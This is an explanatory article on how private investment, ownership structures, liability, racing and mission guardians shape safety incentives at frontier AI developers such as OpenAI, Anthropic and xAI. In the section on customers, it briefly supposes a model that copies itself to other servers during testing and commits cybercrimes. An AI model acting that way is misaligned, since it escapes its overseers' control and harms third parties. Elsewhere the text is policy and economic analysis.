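# Distrust of private capital in the governance of advanced AI

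## What is the worry about private capital, and who owns the leading AI developers?

Frontier developers, the organisations that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, are nearly all companies. Training and running these models takes an enormous amount of computing hardware, and the companies pay for much of it with private capital, which is money from investors who expect a financial return and gain some influence over the company. Alphabet and Meta can also draw on their advertising profits. Many people doubt that an organisation funded by private capital will put public safety first when safety costs money. This doubt recurs in current arguments about company charters, regulation and public ownership.

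People who share this worry may be making a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that profit-seeking developers need outside checks, such as regulators, courts, or directors whom investors did not choose. The strong claim is that profit-seeking companies should not control frontier AI at all, and that control should pass to a nonprofit, to trustees or to the state. The weak claim requires only that what is profitable for investors sometimes harms everyone else. The strong claim also requires that no realistic set of checks would restrain such companies, and that some other owner would do better. Evidence that a company cut corners therefore supports the weak claim directly, but supports the strong claim only when combined with evidence about the alternatives, which is harder to find.

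The leading companies largely concede the weak claim, at least on paper. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic and finds that all three start from the premise that AI matters too much to leave to "purely corporate incentives". But she concludes that they "ultimately move to the beat of the market" whenever mission and money conflict. If she is right, their different legal forms have made little practical difference so far. She also discusses ways to enforce the companies' missions, which puts her closer to the weak claim than the strong one.

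Many Americans distrust both companies and the government on AI. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and in the US government to regulate it effectively. Some 59% had little or no confidence in the companies, and 62% had little or none in the government. Because these figures add up to 121%, at least a fifth of Americans distrusted both. The questions concern different tasks, so the small gap does not show that Americans distrust the government more than the companies. The survey is also more than two years old.

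### The profit motive, rivalry and unaccountable power

Distrust of private capital usually bundles together several worries that have different causes.

The worry about the profit motive is about externalities, the costs and benefits of a decision that fall on people who are not party to it. Suppose a developer can release a model two months sooner by skipping a round of safety tests. Its investors collect the extra revenue. If the model then helps someone attack a hospital's computers, most of the loss falls on patients, and the investors can lose no more than they invested.

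A developer that would have been happy to wait may also release early because it expects a competitor to move first. Investors may intensify such a race, but it can happen without them. Two nonprofits could race for scientific priority, or two governments for military advantage. Anthropic's filing for its 2026 share sale gives some idea of how a company reasons under this pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the company is willing to slow the pace of frontier development only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

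The worry about unaccountable power is that a few people will make decisions that greatly affect the public, and nobody else will be able to overrule or remove them. This worry would remain even if those people had no interest in money. It applies to a founder with a majority of the votes, a board of trustees who choose their own successors, and a government agency that works in secret.

A change of owner may solve one of these problems but leave another unchanged or make it worse. Taking votes away from investors weakens the profit motive, but the new voters answer to fewer people. Nationalisation, the transfer of a company to state ownership and control, would remove private shareholders but could well intensify a race between states.

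### Shareholders, directors and their duties

A share in a company normally gives its owner a claim on part of the profits (a cash-flow right) and a vote on board members and major changes to the company (a control right). The board's directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive and make the largest decisions. Their fiduciary duties legally require them to act loyally and carefully for the corporation and, through it, for its shareholders or its charitable purpose. American courts leave directors a lot of room for honest business judgement, so a board does not break the law merely by spending heavily on safety tests. Directors probably face more pressure from whoever can vote them out than from these legal duties.

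Investors in young technology companies usually make sure they have power over how the company is run. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms, which specialise in financing startups, ask for board seats because the investment is risky. They also receive preferred shares, which carry privileges that ordinary shares lack. As a group they often hold most of the votes, and through the board they can then replace senior managers, approve or refuse budgets, and steer the company towards a sale. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all departed from this pattern when they set up their structures, which Fan and Nguyen attribute to concerns over AI safety.

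How far a company can put other goals ahead of profit depends partly on its legal form. An ordinary corporation exists for the benefit of its shareholders, whereas a nonprofit has no shareholders and may not pay out the money it earns as profits to owners. Its directors must serve its charitable purpose, which a state's attorney general can enforce. This protects the board from investors, but it also prevents the nonprofit from raising money by selling shares, a serious handicap in an industry that needs so much hardware.

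A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run. The law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each of these. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, allows shareholders to sue over how directors balance them but gives the public no such right. A PBC charter therefore permits directors to put safety ahead of returns but does little to make them do so. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a presentation to a legal conference in Hamburg, makes the same point about corporate form in general,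 which it says "confers discretion without directing its exercise".

A company can also stop being a PBC. According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, began as a PBC in Nevada and became an ordinary corporation after about a year. It is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 was harder. Because a nonprofit controlled the business, the company first spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. No comparable public official protects a PBC's purpose, so shareholders who want to drop it mainly need enough votes among themselves.

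### Who owns the developers, and who controls them

Companies can separate votes from profits by issuing more than one class of share. Suppose the founder of a company with 100 shares keeps 10, each with ten votes, and the public buys the other 90, each with one vote. The founder then has a claim on 10% of the profits but holds 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 41% of the companies that first sold shares to the American public in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

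As of December 2026, every developer in the table has some arrangement that gives particular people or bodies more say than their money alone would buy.

| Developer | Who has a claim on the profits | Who has control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, SoftBank (about 13%), other investors, staff | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, which appoints every director and can replace them |
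| Anthropic | Co-founders, staff, public shareholders, Amazon (about 14.6%), Google (about 13.4%) | Trustees without a financial stake elect four of seven directors; the co-founders' special share decides the other three |
| Google DeepMind | Shareholders of Alphabet, its parent company | Alphabet's board; the co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold roughly half of the votes |
| Meta's AI division | Meta's shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of Meta's votes |
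| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders | Elon Musk, who holds most of SpaceX's votes |
| Alibaba (China), maker of the Qwen models | Alibaba's shareholders | A partnership of senior managers, which may nominate a majority of the board |

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company after the reorganisation of October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and staff and other investors held 47%. Money raised in 2026 has diluted those stakes. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, completed a further $30 billion investment in October 2026, which brought its total to $64.6 billion and its holding to about 13%, according to Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), which draws on the group's results.

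The Foundation's control comes from special rights to appoint directors, not from the size of its stake, but the stake does give it a large financial interest in the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the value at the end of 2025. OpenAI once capped what investors could earn, with the excess going to the nonprofit, but Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the caps have gone and the Foundation now holds the same kind of equity as everyone else. A nonprofit can therefore control the company and still benefit directly from a higher share price. The Foundation's proceeds are meant for charitable work, not private enrichment, but a director considering a costly delay would still see how much money the Foundation stood to lose. Under the 2025 plan, all but one of the Foundation's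 directors also took seats on the company's board.

Outside investors do not clearly choose the board at any of the six developers. According to a company filing quoted by Lichtenberg, buyers of Anthropic's public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, in which financiers give orders and managers carry them out. But it does not relieve the worry about unaccountable power, because Musk and Zuckerberg can disregard investors who want more safety testing as easily as those who want faster returns.

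### How much money is involved

Investors without votes can still have influence if a company depends on their money, and the sums are now very large. When Anthropic (2026) announced the close of its share offering on 20 November, it reported that the public sale raised about $93.5 billion. A simultaneous private sale to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, added about $26 billion.

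Most of the money will probably go on computing. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Other published totals are lower. Mowshowitz put the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, based on the October filing, and *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure.

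Anthropic took in $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and made an operating loss of $1.26 billion, according to figures Lévesque cites. At that rate, the $900 billion in commitments equals about twenty years of revenue. But the payments stretch over many years, and the proceeds of the share sale would by themselves cover those due in the first twelve months. Mowshowitz calculates that before the offering Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised. So in the short run, no single investor could control the company by withholding money. Over a longer period, the commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast, which gives the company a strong reason to keep selling more capable models, whoever elects its directors.

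Suppliers also have leverage through their contracts. Broadcom, for instance, provides Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to finance some of the payments for it, and bought about $1 billion of shares in the private sale. Such contracts set when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

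Several of these investors also back more than one competitor. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind outright and holds a stake in Anthropic through Google, while Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI and has now bought Anthropic shares too. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, interprets such stakes as hedges in case the technology companies' own AI work fails, and suspects that the companies stop short of controlling stakes only because larger ones would raise concerns. In principle, an investor with money in two rivals has less to gain from a race between them. But Google's shares in Anthropic carry no vote on general matters, so even if Google wanted both developers to slow down, its shares would not enable it to make Anthropic do so.

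## Why might a profit-seeking developer take more risk than the public would accept?

Honest and careful managers can still take risks that the public would refuse, because a company keeps the gain from releasing a model early but bears only part of any damage. Suppose an early release would earn a company $15 billion but carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $5 trillion. If the company is worth $1 trillion, that is the most its shareholders can lose. The expected damage is $50 billion, but only $10 billion of it falls on shareholders, so the release is still profitable for them on average.

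The company's expected result is the $15 billion gain minus 1% of $1 trillion, or +$5 billion, so a company that cares only about expected profit will release the model. Society's expected result is the same $15 billion minus 1% of $5 trillion, or −$35 billion. The $40 billion difference is the externality, the expected damage beyond what the company could lose.

The company and society disagree about the release only when the chance of catastrophe is between 0.3%, where society breaks even, and 1.5%, where the company breaks even. Below 0.3% the release benefits both, and above 1.5% even a selfish company would hold back. The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the results if the release goes ahead.

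| What changes in the example | Company's expected result | Society's expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | +$5 billion | −$35 billion |
| The chance of catastrophe is 0.2% | +$13 billion | +$5 billion |
| The chance of catastrophe is 2% | −$5 billion | −$85 billion |
| Victims have only an even chance of winning in court, and the company loses nothing if they fail | +$10 billion | −$35 billion |
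| The company must insure the full $5 trillion at a fair price | −$35 billion | −$35 billion |
| The company must insure $20 billion at a fair price | +$4.8 billion | −$35 billion |
| Users gain $40 billion beyond what they pay | +$5 billion | +$5 billion |

The last row matters because externalities can also be benefits. If a model is worth much more to its users than they pay for it, a cautious company may release it too late. But some of the company's gain may come at the expense of its rivals. If $10 billion of the $15 billion came from customers who would otherwise have bought a competitor's model, society's result would be −$45 billion. The example also treats a 1% chance of losing $5 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $50 billion. The public would probably pay more than $50 billion to avoid that risk, so its real threshold is likely below 0.3%.

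### What liability and insurance can change

Lawyers call a party that cannot pay everything it owes "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a party behaves as if it could never owe more than its assets. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as one of $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

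The legal rule affects these two mistakes differently. Suppose the AI company can run a safety test that costs $8 billion in lost time and halves the chance of catastrophe. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, even if it was careful. The test would then reduce the company's expected losses by only $5 billion, so the company wouldn't run it, even though it would save society $25 billion. Under a negligence rule, a company that has taken proper care owes nothing. If the courts treat the test as proper care, running it removes the company's entire expected loss of $10 billion, so the company runs it. This matches Shavell's general result that negligence gives poorly funded parties a stronger incentive to be careful. But the company would then go ahead with the release, and society would still face an expected net loss of $18 billion.

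Full insurance would solve the problem in principle, because the insurer would charge the company $50 billion for the risk. No company would buy this cover voluntarily, because four-fifths of the premium would pay for losses it would never bear without insurance. The law could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that this tends to make companies more careful only if insurers can observe how careful the companies are. If insurers can't, it makes companies less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents.

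More basically, nobody sells this much insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that one company can buy at most $20 billion of coverage, even by combining several policies. The capital behind all American property and casualty insurance is about $1.1 trillion, roughly a fifth of the loss in the example. As the table shows, requiring the company to insure $20 billion would barely affect its decision.

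Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, nevertheless finds little evidence that the largest developers are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they would owe. He considers only losses that commercial insurers could cover, and a company worth $1 trillion can easily pay $20 billion. His finding is therefore compatible with Shavell's argument, which applies to losses greater than the company's worth. For accidents that a developer could pay for, Trout expects other problems to matter more, such as the race for market share and overconfident founders. He also thinks developers spend too little on safety research because rivals share the benefits.

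Some lawyers propose to charge companies for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* would use punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation. A commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute, would apply them to "near-miss" cases, in which a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Suppose a near miss is ten times as likely as the catastrophe in the example. An extra penalty of $400 billion for each near miss, which the company could afford, would then add the missing $40 billion to its expected costs. But American courts have never used punitive damages this way, and constitutional limits might prevent it. LawAI acknowledges elsewhere that the method also fails if a catastrophe is likely to come without a smaller harm first.

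A proposal in Lawfare would instead make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them can't pay for. More victims would receive compensation, and developers would have a reason to monitor one another. But the company considering the release would still lose at most $1 trillion, and its rivals would pay the rest, so joint liability would change its decision only if those rivals could restrain it.

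### How a race reduces safety

In the example, the company decides alone, and waiting costs it only the revenue from an early release. If a rival might release a system first, the company could also lose its position in the market by waiting.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

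A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams don't know their own or each other's capability, and both have chosen the same safety level, s. If one team reduces its level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so it gains se whenever the cut turns a loss into a win, for an expected gain of εse/μ. But the team had a one-in-two chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2.

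The teams cut safety until the AI is so dangerous that a better chance of winning no longer justifies a further cut. This happens at a safety level of s = μ/2e for two teams, or s = μ/ne for n teams, up to a maximum of 1. If μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so teams gain little by skimping on safety and stay safer.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

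| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. For example, with μ at 10 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

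Information makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close behind. Teams are always safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. However, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own, as in the two rows where enmity is 0.5.

The model doesn't depend on the teams wanting profit, so it applies equally to nonprofits and states. Two nonprofits might have very high enmity if each believed that only it could be trusted with powerful AI. Ownership matters in the model only if it changes how much the teams mind losing or how many teams there are.

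Competition seems to push people to take more risk even when they have no investors. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A laboratory game is weak evidence about how a large company's board will act, but the result suggests that this behaviour doesn't require shareholders.

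In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of the externality from that of the contest. He models three developers during the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set one pace for all three, chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

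Removing the contest while leaving the externality in place closes over 90% of the gap between those two probabilities. But the contest's share of the gap depends on which of the two Gan removes first, and it averages 65% over both orders. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the externality accounts for the other 56%.

These percentages are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then made the contest strong enough that developers would choose to spend half their computing power on research, so the contest's large role partly reflects his assumptions. The most important result for ownership is that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partway. Changing the owner of a single company would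 probably have a similarly limited effect.

### Can buyers judge safety?

Another argument for nonprofit ownership is that customers can't always see what they're paying for. In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed that nonprofits exist because of this "contract failure". *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* calls his the leading economic theory of nonprofits. Someone who pays an organisation to feed people abroad, for example, can't easily check whether the food arrives. A business could deliver less than it promised and pay the savings to its owners. The people who run a nonprofit can't keep its profits, so they have less to gain from cheating, and donors have more reason to trust them.

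Safety fits this theory in some respects. A customer can see how often a model writes faulty code, but not whether the developer skipped a test for rare and dangerous behaviour, and independent researchers can't see much more. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, point out that only developers hold the records of how people use their models and what goes wrong. They examined generative AI research published between January 2020 and March 2025 and found that only 4% of companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems in everyday use, such as medical advice, persuasion and misinformation, compared with 6% of universities' papers. The small difference suggests that researchers don't turn to these risks just because they lack a profit motive, although university researchers also had less data to work with.

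The theory also fits poorly in other ways. Hansmann thought that contract failure was much weaker for nonprofits that sell services than for those that rely on donations, and a frontier developer needs to sell services to pay for its computers. He was also concerned with buyers who want a quality they can't check, but many victims of an AI catastrophe would never have bought anything from the developer. Even a customer who could judge this risk perfectly might choose a cheaper, more dangerous model, because most of the risk would be borne by other people.

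Legal scholars have also criticised the theory itself. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) argues that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, because their managers can also benefit from poor quality, through higher pay or less work. An untrustworthy organisation can register as a nonprofit as easily as a trustworthy one, so buyers learn little from the legal form. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) notes that most dental practices are run for profit, although patients can hardly judge the work. Other protections, such as licensing and inspection, may be enough for buyers in such markets, and similar checks could apply to AI whoever owns the developer.

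### Customers, share prices and owners who are also victims

Defenders of commercial developers reply that profit already rewards safety. Customers pay for reliable products, and a bank whose AI agent keeps breaking its software will switch to another supplier. Trout's survey of the economic literature partly supports this for harm to customers. Companies tend to be less careful when customers can't see how safe a product is. More competition can also reduce spending on safety research, because each company has fewer sales to spread the cost over. But when products are close substitutes, companies may compete on safety and even spend more on it than is efficient.

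Customers do much less to prevent harm to outsiders. In one of Trout's examples, a model copies itself to other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes. The developer hasn't sold this model yet, so there are no customers who could stop buying it.

Reputation and share prices could supply some of the missing incentive. If an accident causes $20 billion of damage and investors respond by taking $100 billion off the developer's value, the developer has more than enough reason to prevent it. But share prices add no further deterrent when a catastrophe would do more damage than the company is worth, because they can't fall below zero. The worked example already assumes that the shareholders lose everything, and the release still looks profitable. Investors can punish recklessness in advance only if they know about it. Trout adds that managers who stay for a few years and worry about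 quarterly earnings have little reason to prioritise preventing very rare accidents.

A serious AI accident would also damage the reputation of the whole industry. Trout compares this to Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. The company responsible would bear only part of the reputational damage, and careful companies would suffer too. Each developer therefore has too little reason to protect the reputation they all depend on. Trout also reports that reputation, one of the main forces that might restrain the race between developers, becomes less effective as competition increases.

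A catastrophe would harm owners too, which should make them more careful than the worked example implies. No shareholder or founder would profit from human extinction, and even in a smaller catastrophe, an investor with shares in hundreds of companies would lose money on most of them. But those diversified investors have little say at the leading developers. And a founder who fears death as much as anyone else may still accept more risk than the public would, because founders gain far more from success.

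A rival can further weaken a developer's motive for caution. If a developer believes that its competitor will release an equally dangerous system if it holds back, it expects the same chance of catastrophe either way, so its choice depends only on the difference between winning and losing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this conclusion in a formal model, in which developers race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is" because it hits winner and loser alike.

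This reasoning depends on the rival going ahead anyway. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-maximising firms that can see and respond to each other's progress. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and would permanently end both firms' profits. In equilibrium, the firms race when the risk is low and wait for safety research to catch up ("pacing") when it is high. At intermediate levels either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Shared danger can therefore restrain profit-seeking firms without government action.

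Two firms that care only about profit may prefer to race unless the risk of disaster is very high. Suppose their profits would grow by 8% a year if they raced, and safety research advances half as fast as capabilities can. Keeping pace with safety research would then limit profit growth to 4% a year. In a simple version of the model, where the risk stays constant once the firms pass the safety threshold, they earn more by keeping pace only if racing carries a risk of disaster above roughly 4% a year. At 3%, both firms would prefer to race, but few members of the public would accept a 3% annual chance of a disaster that might kill them. Fudenberg and Koh note that cooperation becomes easier if owners also count their own lives and other people's losses.

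Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms have more trouble pacing when they can hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. This seems to contradict the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which information makes races more dangerous. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep adjusting their speed in response to a rival that cheats, which makes cheating less attractive. Real developers also make such decisions repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide on this point.

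Even developers that would all prefer a slower pace may struggle to agree on one. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere possibility of antitrust action may deter them, since a joint pause could look like an illegal agreement to restrict output. They would also need similar estimates of the danger. In the example with a 4% threshold, a founder who puts the risk at 1% a year will want to race even if the true figure is 10%. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many startups, and the developers that most underestimate the danger will see the least reason to wait.

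## Can a company raise billions from investors and still put its mission first?

Investors have given OpenAI and Anthropic very large sums without gaining control of either. Both rely on mission guardians, directors or trustees whom investors did not choose and who may override investors to serve the company's stated purpose. Weiss warns in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that such arrangements can put off investors and skilled staff, although he thinks a few elite startups can adopt them despite that risk. Anthropic is probably one of these startups, since the public paid about $93.5 billion for shares that carry almost no influence.

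The most sought-after companies can raise the money, but it is less clear whether their guardians can vote freely when the company depends on money, computers and people that others can take away.

### How people without votes can put pressure on a board

Venture capital firms usually fund a startup in rounds, and they can set new conditions each time. Their leverage grows as the startup runs low on cash, because other investors take it as a bad sign if the existing ones refuse to continue. OpenAI seems to have faced such a demand. Fried and Reiter (2026) report in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that SoftBank made new funding conditional on OpenAI removing its cap on investors' returns.

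Weiss gives an example of why even a perfect guardian may give in. Suppose the guardian wants only what is best for society, and a safety feature would add 10 to the net social value of the startup's first product. An investor who cares only about profit threatens to withhold all further money, which would close the company, unless it releases the product immediately without the feature. The guardian will agree whenever the product without the feature is still better for society than no product at all. The last column of the table extends the example to a board that releases anything profitable.

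| Product's value to society without the feature (with it) | Result if the guardian is free to choose | Result if the investor threatens the guardian | Result if the board cares only about profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −15 (−5) | 0, no release | 0, no release | −15 |
| −5 (+5) | +5 | 0, the company closes | −5 |
| +5 (+15) | +15 | +5 | +5 |

In the bottom row, the threat leaves society worse off by 10, although the guardian has made the best choice available. Weiss concludes that only a "fundamentalist" who wanted to minimise risk above all else could resist all such pressure, and that society would lose useful products as a result. But a guardian who sometimes gives in is still worth having, because in the first two rows the guardian prevents a harmful release that a profit-seeking board would go ahead with.

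The investor may also be bluffing. If the product would earn the investor $100 million without the feature and $95 million with it, closing the company would mean giving up $95 million to avoid losing $5 million. An investor might carry out the threat to look tough to other startups, but a guardian who knew the figures should often refuse to give in. The threat works best on a company short of cash, which Anthropic currently isn't.

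Technology companies have additional leverage because they supply computing power as well as money. According to Weiss, deals involving corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the capital that went into generative AI startups in 2023, up to mid-October. Many of these investors care more about early access to new technology or sales of cloud computing than about the return on their shares. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds that Weiss cites, only 11% ranked financial goals above strategic ones.

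A supplier can also hurt a developer much faster than a shareholder can. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once told an interviewer that the company's work would practically stop if Microsoft cut off access to its servers, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter. OpenAI and Anthropic now buy computing power from several companies, so no single supplier has as much leverage as Microsoft had then.

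### Amoral drift and staff who own shares

In the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's theory of amoral drift, a company founded with a social purpose tends to slide back towards maximising profit. Suppose a company with many small shareholders avoids a profitable but polluting activity, and a bidder who would take up that activity offers a high price for the shares. Most shareholders may dislike the pollution, but each knows that their own decision will hardly affect the outcome, so they sell. Directors who want to keep their jobs foresee this and start polluting before a bidder appears.

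A hostile takeover is practically impossible at most of the leading AI developers, because founders, trustees or a foundation hold the decisive votes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the pressure to put profit ahead of the mission comes mainly from "superstakeholders", people and companies that own shares in the developer and also provide something it can't do without. They include the developer's employees and suppliers such as Microsoft.

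Employees who own shares normally have mixed feelings about risk, because a bold strategy might make their shares more valuable but they could lose their jobs if it fails. Skilled AI researchers have much less to fear, because a competitor would quickly hire them. They may also have a great deal to gain. In February 2024 OpenAI arranged for its staff to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

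The chapter's main evidence is the failed dismissal of Altman in November 2023. OpenAI's nonprofit board took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The chapter's explanation is, by its own account, partly speculative. Staff may have wanted to protect the value of their shares, but they may also have been loyal to Altman or lost confidence in the board. Employees can also use this leverage in favour of safety. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example, and a developer that neglects safety risks losing researchers who care about it.

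One possible remedy is to give staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it doesn't. Such awards usually run for about three years, which is long enough to penalise staff for a privacy scandal but too short to cover dangers that might take a decade to appear. Somebody would also have to measure safety, and a board drifting from the mission could choose lenient measures. An outside body such as Anthropic's trust might be a more reliable judge.

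A company could instead borrow money to pay its staff in cash. Under one proposal, it would issue low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute everyone else's holdings. According to the chapter, too few lenders would probably accept a low return for the sake of a company's mission. Developers with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could now afford to pay more in cash without borrowing. But a developer that did so alone would struggle to recruit people if its rivals offered them shares.

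### Founders, rivals and parent companies

Founders can also threaten to leave. Investors in young companies often care more about the founders than about the product, and Weiss notes that if a founder leaves early, investors may be left with shares in what they see as an empty shell. A guardian who overrules a famous founder on safety therefore risks losing the investors too.

Guardians also depend on founders for information, because directors who don't work on a technology every day rarely understand it as well as the people who built it. They may block a safe product because they wrongly suspect the founders of playing down its dangers. Weiss thinks profit-seeking founders may therefore be better judges of some technical risks, such as the risk that an AI system that controls nuclear missiles might escape human control. But founders who know more than the board can mislead it more easily.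 Guardians could reduce both problems by hiring their own technical experts, without giving founders more power.

Competition makes restraint harder even if nobody threatens the guardians. Fried and Reiter point out that engineers may take an abandoned project to another company or start their own company to pursue it. If several rivals are close behind, stopping one developer's project protects the public less, so guardians have less reason to accept the cost.

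A parent company can apply most of these pressures at once, because it owns the shares, pays the bills and provides the computers. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. One option they considered was a structure that nonprofits use. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

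DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with when they sought independence from Google. They had already sold the company, and DeepMind depended on its parent for money, so their strongest threat was probably to resign. The talks failed, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. The failure shows that a subsidiary's leaders can't obtain independence just by asking for it, even if the parent has let them run their own research for years. It doesn't show that Google made DeepMind's research less safe.

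### Would capping profits help?

Another approach is to limit investors' returns. OpenAI formerly capped returns at up to 100 times the original investment, partly to give investors and staff less reason to put profit ahead of safety. Weiss doubts that caps have this effect. A technology company that mainly wants early access to models loses little when its direct returns are capped. Founders can also profit through other businesses that trade with the developer. OpenAI reportedly did business, or discussed doing so, with several companies in which Altman had an interest.

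A cap can even turn an investor against a safety measure. In another of Weiss's examples, two investors each own half of a company worth $100 million. A new safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, or lower it to $90 million because of its cost. An investor without a cap gains $2.5 million on average and supports the feature. An investor with a cap of $50 million gains nothing if the feature succeeds and loses $5 million if it fails. This investor loses $2.5 million on average, and so has a financial reason to oppose the feature.

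But a cap near the current value of the shares would discourage reckless decisions for the same reason. In the earlier example of an early release with a 1% chance of catastrophe, ordinary shareholders would gain on average. Shareholders already at their cap would gain nothing and could still lose everything, so they would want to wait. For a technology that might cause a catastrophe, this caution could be worth the loss of some useful projects. The more serious problem is that few investors would put new money into a company if they had almost nothing to gain, and a cap high enough to attract them might not change their behaviour.

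### Too little or too much?

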